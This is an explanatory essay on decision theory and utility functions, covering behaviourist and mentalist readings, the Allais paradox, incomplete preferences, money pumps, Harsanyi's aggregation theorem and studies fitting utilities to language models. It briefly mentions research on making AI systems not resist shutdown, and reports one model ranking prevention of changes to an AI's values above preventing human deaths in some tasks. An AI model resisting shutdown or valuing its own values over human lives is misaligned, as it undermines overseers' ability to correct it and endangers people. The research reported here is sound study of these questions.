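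The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strict behaviourism in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). Moscati (2021), in *On the recent philosophy of decision theory*, quotes their claim that "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonymous. For them, Ann prefers soup to curry if and only if she would choose soup, given the choice. They accept only choices as evidence for an economic theory, and treat theories that predict the same choices as the same theory. Binmore also takes a utility function to describe consistent choices, not what causes them.

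A more cautious position is that people behave *as if* they maximised expected utility. Milton Friedman and Savage took this position in 1948, writing that their hypothesis did not assert that anyone consciously calculates expected utilities. An economist can hold this view without having an opinion about what goes on in Ann's mind.

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, points out that people choose from habit, impulse and a sense of obligation as well as after careful thought. An advantage of ignoring the mind is that a behaviourist can describe all these choices with the same mathematics, if they are consistent, without settling which motive was at work. Researchers have even applied the theory to rats and pigeons, whose psychology presumably differs from ours in important ways.

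Mentalists want to know why people choose as they do. Dietrich and List give the example of Franz, who leaves his office to buy a cappuccino because he wants coffee and believes that the café has some and the office doesn't. They accuse Gul and Pesendorfer of confusing the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up pots to support theories about the people who used them, and an economist whose only evidence was Ann's choices could likewise have a theory about her desires. Economists also have other evidence, and Schipper (2009) argues in *How mindless is standard economics really?* that standard economics already makes meaningful use of it.

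Moscati reports two further objections to identifying preference with choice. One is that choices also depend on beliefs. If Ann orders soup because she thinks the curry contains nuts, her order doesn't show which dish she would rather eat. The other is that game theory needs preferences between outcomes that a player can't choose. Ann may prefer letting Ben pick his own dinner to picking it for him, but she can't choose what he picks.

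These objections show that economists need a richer notion than actual choice, but not that utilities are real quantities in the mind. Dietrich and List propose that we believe in whatever our best scientific theories refer to, unless we have independent reasons to doubt those theories. Moscati replies that this only stipulates that preferences are real. Some serious theories of choice explain decisions by simple rules of thumb, without mentioning preferences. Ann might follow the rule "order what Ben is having, or curry if he is having nothing". Her choices of her own dish would then fit the utilities in the economist's table without her having weighed anything.

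### The same preferences in a different mind

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that the representation theorems can't settle what Ann's beliefs and utilities are, as philosophers have often hoped they would. We can represent a cash machine as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic, but this doesn't make it one. Similarly, Ann may not be an expected utility maximiser even if we can represent her as one.

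In their main example, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, yet he still prefers and chooses the actions that keep her safe. The theorem works from preferences alone, so it gives the same probabilities and utilities as before the blow, even though they no longer describe his beliefs and desires.

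The philosopher Lyle Zynda made a related point about belief in 2000. An agent with different beliefs can have the same preferences if she combines those beliefs with her utilities by a different rule. For example, suppose Ann doesn't know whether the kitchen has enough curry for two. If she orders two curries and there is only one, Ben will get nothing. If she orders two soups, she and Ben will certainly get them. On the usual description, Ann assigns a probability of 2/3 to there being enough curry, and she maximises expected utility.

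We can also describe her beliefs on a scale from 1 to 10, by multiplying each probability by 9 and adding 1. Her belief that there is enough curry becomes 7 and her belief that there isn't becomes 4. These are not probabilities, even on a stretched scale, because they add up to 11 when they should add up to the value for certainty, which is 10. Ann now needs a new rule, which is to multiply each utility by the matching belief, add the results, and subtract the sum of the utilities.

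| | Belief that there is enough curry | Belief that there is not | Score for two curries | Score for two soups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 2/3 | 1/3 | (2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.73 | (2/3 × 0.7) + (1/3 × 0.7) = 0.7 |
| The other rule | 7 | 4 | (7 × 1) + (4 × 0.2) − 1.2 = 6.6 | (7 × 0.7) + (4 × 0.7) − 1.4 = 6.3 |

She orders the curries under both descriptions. The scores in the lower row are nine times those in the upper row for every choice she could face, so we can't distinguish the descriptions by observing her choices. Savage's theorem guarantees only that a single set of *probabilities* fits her preferences when used to calculate expected utility. It doesn't rule out beliefs of another form, combined by another rule.

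A natural reply is that the two rows describe the same state of mind in different units. Zynda accepts this and concludes that only the features common to every such description are real. On this view, it is a fact that Ann thinks there is more likely to be enough curry than not, but there is no fact about how much more likely she thinks it is. Meacham and Weisberg object to this conclusion. People take longer to decide which of two things to bet on when they find them nearly equally likely, and this delay is hard to explain without facts about how far apart their degrees of belief are.

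The same trick works on utilities. Suppose the real strengths of Ann's desires are the squares of the economist's numbers, and she averages the square roots of these strengths when she compares gambles. Her desire for two soups is then 0.49 instead of 0.7, on a scale where the best dinner is 1 and the worst 0. Since the square root of 0.49 is 0.7, all her choices stay the same. But she is now cautious, because she accepts two soups, which she wants only to degree 0.49, in place of a gamble whose average strength of desire is 0.7. A behaviourist will see no difference between the cautious Ann and the original one. A mentalist can think that only one description is true of her, but will need evidence other than her choices to find out which.

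### From describing choices to advising on them

Meacham and Weisberg also criticise the argument that people ought to maximise expected utility because their preferences ought to obey the axioms. At most, it follows that people ought to be representable as maximising expected utility. Suppose that drinking a fine whisky has the highest expected utility for Jones, given his real beliefs and desires. He could pour it down the sink and still obey the axioms, provided that his preferences as a whole were ones a puritan might have.

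The argument also needs the premise that the utilities and probabilities we derive from consistent preferences are the agent's real ones. Meacham and Weisberg argue that this premise is either unsupported or trivial. If it is a claim about psychology, we have no evidence for it, because we have never met anyone whose preferences are that consistent. If it is a definition of "utility" and "degree of belief", then everyone who has utilities automatically maximises their expected value, and it makes no sense to advise them to do so.

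A mentalist could reply that the stories about Holmes and Jones are impossible, because desiring something just is being in a state that tends to make one choose it. The philosopher David Lewis thought that decision theory systematises common-sense platitudes of this kind. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this adds an assumption about the mind to the theorem, and that common sense doesn't support such a close connection between desire and choice. For example, many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would rather leave the room than brush one off the desk. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* also disputes a well-known argument, associated with Lewis and Donald Davidson, that uses the theorems to work out what someone believes and desires from the physical facts about them.

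The philosopher David Christensen tried to replace the assumption about psychology with a norm. If Ann is more confident that there is enough curry than that there isn't, she ought to prefer betting that there is enough to betting that there isn't, for the same prize. This norm connects her preferences to her real beliefs, but beliefs on the scale from 1 to 10 also satisfy it, because they are in the same order as the probabilities. Meacham and Weisberg's own example, which replaces each probability p below 1 with 1/(1 − p) − 2, satisfies it too. Ann's belief that there isn't enough curry would then be −0.5.

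Another reply is to settle for the weaker conclusion that Ann ought to choose as if she maximised expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg say this "gives up the game", because it only repeats the premise that she ought to obey the axioms. They are right that the conclusion adds no further norm, but the theorem still gives a convenient summary of her choices.

Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues instead that mentalism is preferable when we use decision theory to describe people, but that we need behaviourism when we use it to say how they should choose. The cautious Ann illustrates one reason to think so. If her desires have real strengths, we can ask why she should average those strengths and not their square roots, and the axioms don't settle this, because she obeys them either way. A behaviourist doesn't face this question, because behaviourism defines her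 utilities as whatever numbers make the averages match her preferences. Advising her to maximise expected utility then amounts to advising her to be consistent.

Critics object that advice to be consistent is too weak. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality* reports the argument that a behaviourist theory can't restrict what people choose in new situations. If Ann has never seen squid on a menu, whatever she orders will reveal what she prefers. *Judgementalism about normative decision theory* (Thoma 2019) describes a mentalist alternative defended by Richard Bradley, in which preferences are overall judgements about which option is more desirable, and rationality requires people to choose in line with them. Ann can then go wrong in a single choice, by judging that the soups would be better and ordering the curry anyway. Strict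 behaviourism can't describe this familiar kind of irrationality.

### Does everything maximise something?

Ben's preferences were circular (curry over pasta, pasta over soup and soup over curry), so he had no utility function over the three dishes. But we can include the dish he turned down in each outcome, so that "soup instead of curry" and "soup instead of pasta" are different outcomes. We then give 1 to the three outcomes he chooses ("curry instead of pasta", "pasta instead of soup" and "soup instead of curry") and 0 to the three he rejects. These numbers fit all his choices, so Ben has a utility function over the new outcomes.

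We can always find a utility function that fits what someone does, by giving 1 to doing exactly that in exactly those circumstances and 0 to everything else. A stone rolling downhill also maximises such a function. If we allow these functions, the claim that an agent maximises utility rules out no behaviour. Meacham and Weisberg illustrate this complaint with a driver who goes three miles further for petrol that costs ten cents a gallon less, and spends more on the extra fuel than he saves. We could say that he loves a bargain so much that the trip was worth it. But if we always do this, utility becomes whatever part of a preference beliefs don't explain, and psychologists can no longer say that impulses and biases stop people from getting what they want.

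In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome answers that we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Suppose Ann is paying and curry is the most expensive dish. Ben may then have a good reason to care whether he chose soup over curry, which was considerate, or over pasta, so we may count these as two outcomes. If he has no such reason, they are the same outcome and his preferences really are circular. Broome's rule gives the axioms content again, but it requires a standard for which preferences are rational. People who agree with David Hume that reason doesn't tell us what to want will not accept such a standard.

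The philosopher James Dreier, who is sympathetic to Hume, uses the agent's own preferences to distinguish outcomes. Two outcomes are different if the agent prefers one to the other, whether or not anyone else thinks the difference matters. This rule is hard to apply if preferences are only choices, because Ben can never choose between "soup instead of curry" and "soup instead of pasta", which come from different menus. A mentalist can ask him whether he cares which dish he turned down, and he may say no, so the rule constrains a mentalist theory more than a behaviourist one.

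Detailed descriptions of outcomes cause trouble for mentalists too. Thoma observes that we ordinarily explain someone's behaviour by a simple desire, such as the desire to drink some coffee. Preferences in decision theory are about much more detailed outcomes, such as drinking coffee in the morning, on a day when one isn't running late and there is enough left for one's flatmate. She doubts that people have a separate attitude to every such outcome, even when they choose deliberately and for reasons. She therefore recommends reading preferences as patterns of choice, from which we can try to infer the simpler desires behind them. But she concedes to mentalism that economists must describe the options in a way that fits what the agent believes about them. If Ben didn't notice that curry was on the menu, they cannot describe his meal as "soup instead of curry".

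Economists can also keep the claim that people maximise utility from being empty by deciding how to describe the options before they look at the choices. If they say in advance that only the dishes matter to Ben, his circular choices prove them wrong. They may then discover that he cares about the bill and revise the description, but the new one has to predict choices they haven't yet seen. Calling someone a utility maximiser is informative to the extent that economists have committed to a description in this way.

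### What there is in Ben to value

Suppose Ben's preferences now obey the axioms, and he finds soup exactly as good as a 0.7 chance of curry and a 0.3 chance of nothing. For a behaviourist, soup's utility of 0.7 records which gambles Ben would take and doesn't measure anything else in him. On this view, if Ann says she values Ben's utility, she can only mean that she wants him to have what he prefers and to face the risks he would choose. This fits the LessWrong commenter's description of a utility function as an abstract mathematical thing. But Ann need not be valuing an abstraction, because Ben's preferences are facts about Ben, and people often want their friends to get their way.

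For a mentalist, there may be something more. Ben may badly want the last of the curry, or he may ask for it from habit and hardly care, and his choices could be the same in both cases. Ann could reasonably give him the curry in the first case and keep it in the second. She would be valuing the strength of his desire, which the economist's number might not measure. His desire for soup could be 0.49 on a scale where the number derived from his gambles is 0.7. If Ben were like Holmes, his choices might even lead him away from what he wants, and Ann would serve his desires badly by promoting the function that fits his choices. She would have to look at more than what he orders. Harsanyi, whom Dietrich and List quote on this point, wrote in 1955 that we have two indicators of other people's utility: their choices and their expressions of satisfaction or dissatisfaction.

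## Do people and machines that break the axioms have utility functions?

The LessWrong commenter's first reason for not valuing other people's utility functions was that people aren't rational and so don't have them. Ben's circular preferences over curry, pasta and soup are an extreme case, but many sensible people break the axioms in milder ways. How much of a utility function they still have depends on which axiom they break and how badly.

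### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known example in 1953. In a version with dollars, someone will draw one of 100 numbered tickets. She first chooses between options A and B, and then between C and D.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
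| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A over B because they would rather have $1 million for certain than take even a 1% risk of getting nothing. Many of them also choose D over C because a 10% chance of $5 million looks much better than an 11% chance of $1 million.

No VNM utility function fits both choices. If the expected utility of A is higher than that of B, then

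u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m) + 0.89 × u($1m) + 0.01 × u($0).

Subtracting 0.89 × u($1m) from both sides gives

0.11 × u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m) + 0.01 × u($0).

If the expected utility of D is higher than that of C, then

0.10 × u($5m) + 0.90 × u($0) > 0.11 × u($1m) + 0.89 × u($0),

and subtracting 0.89 × u($0) from both sides gives

0.10 × u($5m) + 0.01 × u($0) > 0.11 × u($1m).

This is the reverse of what the first choice required, whatever numbers we give the three prizes.

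The two choices break independence and its counterpart in Savage's theory, the sure-thing principle. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so they shouldn't affect either choice. Without them, choosing between A and B is the same as choosing between C and D. Savage favoured A and D at first, but after setting out the tickets as in the table, he decided he had made a mistake and switched from D to C. Allais thought the mistake was in the axiom, because a reasonable person can value certainty for its own sake. In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky showed people written arguments for both positions, and most of those who had broken the principle continued to break it.

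How often people make this pair of choices depends heavily on how the experimenter presents them. In a 1979 version that Tversky ran with Daniel Kahneman using much smaller prizes, 61% of respondents chose this pair. But Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, re-examined 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the finding "fragile". It tends to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when experimenters describe each option as a simple list of probabilities. In some other designs it tends to reverse, with people favouring B and C.

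Allais also devised a simpler test, which reduces the chance of winning in both options by the same factor. Someone might prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair only divides each chance of winning in the first by four, so independence requires the same choice in both. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022), which covers 14,909 observations from 39 articles, reports that this *common-ratio effect* also varies with the design of the experiment.

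Some of these apparent violations may be mistakes. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) discusses an argument by McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues that the usual test is biased when people choose with some randomness. Cutting the chances of winning to a quarter also cuts the difference in expected utility to a quarter, so people are more likely to choose the worse option by accident in the second pair. Someone whose preferences obey the axioms and who prefers the certain $3,000 will therefore sometimes appear to violate them. McGranaghan and colleagues suggest asking people how much each lottery is worth to them instead.

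Even someone who really does prefer A and D can have a utility function in a weaker sense. If her ranking of lotteries is complete, transitive and continuous, then numbers can represent it. They just aren't the expected values of the numbers for the prizes. The economist John Quiggin proposed a different rule for combining the prizes in 1982, and Buchak later defended a similar one as rational. We start with the utility of the worst prize and add each step up to a better prize, multiplied by a *weight* that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. Suppose the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2, and the weight is the square of the chance. Then

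A = 1

B = 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901

C = 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121

D = 0.10² × 2 = 0.02.

This person prefers A to B and D to C, as Allais expected. She has no VNM utility function, but she does have utilities for prizes and a consistent attitude to risk, and Ann could take both into account when choosing a gamble on her behalf.

### Preferences with gaps

People can also break completeness. Suppose Ben has no preference between curry and soup. He prefers curry with bread to plain curry, but he still has no preference between curry with bread and soup. If he had been indifferent between plain curry and soup, adding bread would have made him prefer the curry, so his preferences have a *gap* rather than a tie.

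A single utility function can't represent this gap. Treating it as a tie would give soup the same number as both plain curry and curry with bread, but curry with bread needs a higher number than plain curry.

The game theorist Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that even if a person doesn't rank every pair of lotteries, there is a utility function that agrees with all the preferences he does have, provided that he obeys versions of the other axioms. If Ben prefers one lottery to another, the function gives the one he prefers a higher expected utility. But it also ranks pairs of lotteries that Ben doesn't, so we can't recover his preferences from it.

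Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem in 2004 by using a *set* of utility functions. They proved that if someone's preferences among lotteries obey independence, transitivity and a form of continuity, then there is a set of utility functions such that

lottery L is at least as good as lottery M if and only if every function in the set gives L at least as high an expected utility as M.

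Suppose Ben cares about flavour and about how well he will sleep, and has no settled way to trade them off. Two functions can then represent his preferences, one for flavour and one for sleep.

| Option | Utility for flavour | Utility for sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Curry with bread | 4 | 2 |
| Plain curry | 2 | 1 |
| Soup | 1 | 4 |
| Coin toss between curry with bread and soup | 2.5 | 3 |

Both functions rank curry with bread above plain curry, so Ben prefers it. One ranks soup above both curries and the other ranks it below both, so he has no preference between soup and either curry. Both rank the coin toss above plain curry, so he prefers the toss, even though he has no preference between plain curry and one of the toss's two possible results. If Ann wants Ben to have what he prefers, she can't use his preferences to choose between curry and soup, but if she brings curry, she should bring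 the bread too.

### Can someone exploit them?

Ben lost three dollars earlier because his preferences were circular, and defenders of the other axioms have looked for similar money pumps against people who break those axioms.

We can sell someone who prefers A to B and D to C a series of trades that leaves her with less money than if she had made none, whichever ticket she draws. Suppose she learns that her ticket is number 11 or lower, but not which one it is. She now has to compare a certain million with a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. If she would prefer the gamble, we start her off with option B and charge her a dollar to swap it for A before the draw. If her ticket turns out to be above 11, she gets the same million she would have got from B, minus the dollar. If it is 11 or lower, we charge her another dollar to swap her certain million for the gamble, which she would have had if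 she had kept B. If she would prefer the certain million, we do the same with C in place of B and D in place of A.

She can avoid this if she foresees the second swap. She can refuse to pay for A, knowing that she would later go back to the gamble. Or she can pay for A and keep it as planned when the second swap is offered, which the philosopher Edward McClennen called *resolute choice*. Critics reply that resolute choice requires her to turn down something she now prefers for the sake of an earlier plan.

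The money pump argument is even weaker against gaps in preference. Suppose Ben has a voucher for curry with bread, and he has no preference between soup and curry, whether or not the curry comes with bread. If someone offers him soup for the voucher, he might accept, and he might then accept the same person's offer of plain curry for the soup. He would have lost the bread and gained nothing. But he could have refused either swap without going against any preference, whereas with circular preferences he wanted every swap that made him poorer.

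The philosopher Elliott Thornley points out that Ben can protect himself by never choosing an option he likes less than one he has already turned down. After giving up the curry with bread, he refuses the plain curry and keeps the soup. This rule never makes him choose something he likes less than what he has. Sami Petersen has formalized the idea and proved that a rule of this kind keeps an agent with incomplete preferences from ending up with something it likes less than another option it could have had. However, the rule makes Ben's choices depend on his past. He might swap soup for plain curry if he started with soup, but not if he started with curry and bread.

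In a LessWrong post alternatively titled *Complete Markets Have Complete Preferences*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that gaps hurt even someone who never gets caught this way, because he misses out on gains. They treat an agent with gaps as a committee whose members can each veto a swap. In Ben's case, one member cares about flavour and the other about sleep. Suppose he is equally likely to start the evening with plain curry or with soup. If he has plain curry, someone will offer him soup, and if he has soup, someone will offer him curry with bread. The flavour member vetoes the first swap and the sleep member vetoes the second, so he ends up with plain curry half the time and soup half the time.

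The two members could instead agree in advance not to use these vetoes. Ben would then get soup half the time, as before, and curry with bread instead of plain curry the other half, so both members are better off. If the chances are uneven, the members can allow some swaps only part of the time. For example, if Ben starts with plain curry 30% of the time and soup 70% of the time, he should always swap plain curry for soup, but swap soup for curry with bread only three times in seven. His chance of soup stays at 70%, and he gets curry with bread the other 30% of the time. John Wentworth and David Lorell conclude that an agent with gaps like Ben's has a reason to fill them, and that the only stable end point is to maximise a utility function.

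They present this as a sketch and list several problems with it. The committee members ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they make the agreement. The members must also share beliefs about which offers will come. If the offers or the members' information can change over time, the agreement may have to be a policy for responding to offers rather than a fixed set of new preferences. Ben can follow such a policy without coming to prefer soup to plain curry. He only has to notice that accepting both swaps gives him a better lottery than refusing both, which his incomplete preferences already imply. So a far-sighted agent who knows the odds has a good reason to plan, but the argument doesn't show that his preferences must become complete.

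Thornley's interest in these gaps comes from AI safety. He has proposed giving AI systems incomplete preferences so that they won't resist shutdown, and the committee argument was partly a response to this proposal.

### Fitting utilities to language models

Researchers have also asked whether utility functions fit the choices of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 outcomes as short sentences, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order, because models sometimes favour a letter regardless of what it stands for.

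An ordinary utility function can't represent a model that chooses the kayak 16 times out of 20. Mazeika and colleagues therefore used an approach that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which an outcome's utility varies randomly around an average each time someone asks. If outcome x has average utility μ(x) and variance σ²(x), then

probability of choosing x over y = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

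where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below z. Suppose the kayak's average utility is 1 point higher than a coffee mug's, and both variances are 0.5. Then z is 1, and the model should choose the kayak about 84% of the time. A computer adjusts the averages and variances until the predicted frequencies match the observed ones as closely as possible.

The researchers then tested these utilities on comparisons they had left out of the fitting. The utilities for GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, predicted its more frequent choice in 92.0% of them. For a program that answered at random, the figure was 50.3%. More capable models had more accurate utilities, with a correlation of about 0.76 between accuracy and a model's score on a standard test of knowledge. They also had fewer circular preferences, which made up less than 1% of the sampled triples for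 the largest models. Their utilities for lotteries were closer to the expected utilities of the outcomes, which VNM utility requires them to equal.

This experiment can't easily detect gaps, because the models had to choose. When GPT-4o compared $3,000 with a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. When the sum was changed to $1,000 or $10,000, it chose the same option in either order. Mazeika and colleagues interpret answers like the first as indifference, and show that treating them as ties improves the fit. But the model could instead have a gap between the two options, like Ben's gap between curry and soup. A tie would break if the sum rose to $3,001, but the changes in this example were far too large to test that.

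*Utility Engineering* reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found such a ranking again when they offered the model four answers, each favouring one country in the pair. When they added "No preference" as a fifth answer, GPT-4o chose it for every pair among 11 countries. Developers may have trained the model to give a diplomatic answer when one is available, though, and it might still favour some countries when it has to choose, so this result isn't decisive. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models for their stated preferences and allowed neutral answers, the share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100%. Forced choices may therefore often hide cases where a model values two options equally or has no preference between them at all.

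A model's utilities can also change from one task to the next. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose among 50 outcomes, either with no surrounding task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall order hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between tasks, but on average 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two of the tasks. The researchers also set the utility of "no change" to zero so that they could compare ratios of utilities. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio in one task was 2.47 times the ratio in another. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions when it was writing a school essay, but for none of them when it had no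 surrounding task.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models respond sensibly when an option improves. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and compared every version with the same 30 other statements. A better version should win at least as often as a worse one. On average across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences passed this test. The test is strict, since a single small dip fails a sequence, and the general trend was usually upward. The models could also usually identify the better version, choosing it about 97% of the time in direct comparisons between two versions.

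Ajayi and colleagues found no steady improvement with model size, contrary to *Utility Engineering*. Without extra reasoning, the smallest of three related OpenAI models passed 25.3% of the time, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Letting them reason before answering raised these scores to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%, but it lowered the score of a model from another developer. The two papers measure different things, which may explain part of the disagreement. A utility function can predict most choices between different outcomes, such as a coffee mug and $5,000, even if it is unreliable about small improvements to a single outcome.

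A good fit also doesn't show that a model wants the outcomes with high utilities. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven models and correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and other texts, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won a competition. Other models judged the texts without knowing what the sponsor had promised. Texts written for an outcome the model ranked highly beat texts written for one it ranked low 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, so the fitted utilities had no detectable effect on how well the models wrote. The models were capable of writing better, because the texts they wrote when simply urged to do their best won 76.8% of the time.

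Ann can't get around Ben's inconsistencies by asking a chatbot for his utilities, either. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) studied systems that use a language model to estimate how much a person would pay for various things. If the model estimates that Ben would pay $12 for curry and $9 for soup, it should also estimate that he would pay $3 to swap soup for curry. The researchers found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the model's answers.

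### How good does the fit have to be?

The commenter is right that many people have no utility function, if that means numbers that match all their preferences exactly. But by this standard the commenter probably has none either, as the phrase "try to be a rational agent" suggests. It is more useful to treat having a utility function as a matter of degree. When a shopper's purchases don't fit any utility function, economists calculate how much of her budget she would have to be wasting for them to fit, a measure that Sydney Afriat developed. A shopper who wastes 2% of her budget is close to having a utility function, unlike one who wastes 40%.

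An approximate utility function can still guide someone who wants to respect Ben's preferences. Suppose he almost always prefers a hot meal to a cold one, and is inconsistent only about which hot meal he prefers. Ann can plan on a hot meal and ask him that night which one he wants. She can use how well the function fits his choices to judge how far to trust it and where it is likely to fail. But when two of his choices conflict, she can't determine from any measure of fit which one expresses what he really wants.

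Ben's welfare, meaning how well his life goes for him, doesn't depend on how well a utility function fits his choices. A newborn baby has no preferences among lotteries, but it can be warm and fed or cold and hungry, and its parents can care which. Ben's toothache hurts just as much if his preferences over dinner are circular. A good fit also doesn't show that there is any welfare to care about. *Utility Engineering* fitted utilities to GPT-4o that predicted its choices well, but they would do so whether or not anything could go well or badly for GPT-4o.

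## Does a person's utility measure how well her life goes?

Ann's utility was 1 when she and Ben both had curry and 0.2 when only she did. That gap reflects how much she wants Ben to eat and may have little to do with her own welfare. Even if Ann cared only about herself, her VNM utilities might not measure her welfare, because they also depend on her attitude to risk.

### Choosing against one's own good

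In his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*, the economist Amartya Sen distinguished two ways of acting out of concern for others. In *sympathy*, another person's situation affects one's own welfare. If Ann gives Ben her curry because seeing him go hungry would ruin her evening, she may be better off. In *commitment*, a person does something even though she expects another option to leave her better off. Ann might know that she would forget about Ben once her curry arrived, but give it to him anyway because she thinks it wrong to let him go hungry. The same utility function can fit her choice in both cases, even though giving the curry away raises her welfare in the first and lowers it in the second.

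Suppose a mother takes a second job to pay for her daughter's training. Her welfare would be 6 without the job and is 4 with it, including any enjoyment she gets from her daughter's success. She prefers to take the job, so her utility is higher with it. An economist who mistook her utility for her welfare would conclude that the job made her better off and that she had sacrificed nothing. That would be right only if getting what she wants were what makes a person's life go well.

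Dietrich points out in *Welfare vs. Utility* (2026) that a person's choices reveal what is better for her only if she is pursuing her own welfare, rather than pursuing an altruistic aim or giving in to a temptation. It is safer to ask her, or someone else, which option would be better for her. The economist who interviewed Ann could therefore interview her again and ask which gamble would be better for her, instead of which she prefers. If her answers obey the axioms, they also have a VNM utility function, in which Ben's dinner matters only as far as it affects Ann's own life.

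Like Broome, Greaves uses rankings of this second kind in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, although Harsanyi worked with preferences. Using such rankings sets altruism aside but leaves the problem of risk.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Utilitarians hold that one outcome is better than another if it contains more total welfare. According to Greaves, the classical utilitarians said very little to justify adding welfare up. Bentham told his readers to sum an act's good and bad effects on everyone, but he didn't explain why they should add them. In 1955, Harsanyi offered an argument for doing so.

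His *aggregation theorem* has the premises that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk applied to gifts of fruit. Each person's ranking of lotteries, by how good they are for her, obeys von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and so does the ranking by how good they are overall. A *Pareto principle* connects the two: a lottery that is at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is also better for someone. It follows that we can choose a VNM utility function for each person such that

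lottery L is at least as good overall as lottery M if and only if the expected value of u_Ann + u_Ben + … is at least as high for L as for M.

The proof by Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also works with dinners. Suppose Ann and Ben eat in different restaurants, so neither meal affects the other person. For each of them, having curry is the best outcome, with utility 1, and going without dinner is the worst, with utility 0. Pasta has utility 0.8 for Ann, and soup has utility 0.5 for Ben. Overall goodness is measured on a separate scale, from 0 if both go without dinner to 1 if both have curry. Suppose it is 0.6 if Ann has curry and Ben goes without, and 0.4 if Ben has curry and Ann goes without. We want to find the overall value of Ann having pasta and Ben having soup.

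The proof compares two tosses of a fair coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Joint toss | Pasta for Ann, soup for Ben | Nothing for either |
| Split toss | Pasta for Ann, nothing for Ben | Nothing for Ann, soup for Ben |

Both tosses give Ann a 50% chance of pasta and Ben a 50% chance of soup. The tosses are therefore equally good for each person and, by the Pareto principle, equally good overall.

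The split toss gives a half chance of pasta for Ann alone and a half chance of soup for Ben alone, so its value is the average of the values of those two outcomes. For Ann, pasta is exactly as good as a 0.8 chance of curry. If Ben gets nothing in either case, then by the Pareto principle pasta for Ann alone is exactly as good overall as a 0.8 chance of curry for Ann alone. Curry for Ann alone has value 0.6, so pasta for Ann alone has value 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Similarly, soup for Ben alone has value 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The value of the split toss is therefore (0.48 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.34.

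The joint toss must also have a value of 0.34. Its value is half that of pasta for Ann and soup for Ben, because tails is worth 0. So

overall value of pasta for Ann and soup for Ben = 0.68 = 0.6 × u_Ann(pasta) + 0.4 × u_Ben(soup).

The unit of a VNM scale is arbitrary, so we can multiply Ann's utilities by 0.6 and Ben's by 0.4, treat the results as their new scales, and add them without further weights. The proof also assumes that any meal for Ann can go with any meal for Ben, an assumption Harsanyi did not state at first.

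People who care about equality may reject the first step. With the joint toss, Ann and Ben either both eat or both go hungry, whereas with the split toss exactly one of them eats. Someone who cares about equality may think the joint toss is better, even though each person's chances are the same in both. The LessWrong commenter held that the total value of everyone's happiness, freedom and fulfilment doesn't divide into one share per person. Harsanyi's premises imply that it does, so the commenter would have to reject at least one premise.

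In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond attacked a different premise, that the overall ranking obeys independence. Suppose there is one portion of curry, and it would be equally good for Ann or Ben to have it. Tossing a coin for it seems fairer than handing it to Ann. But under independence, the toss can't be better than giving the curry to Ann, because its two possible results are equally good.

### Sen and Weymark's objection

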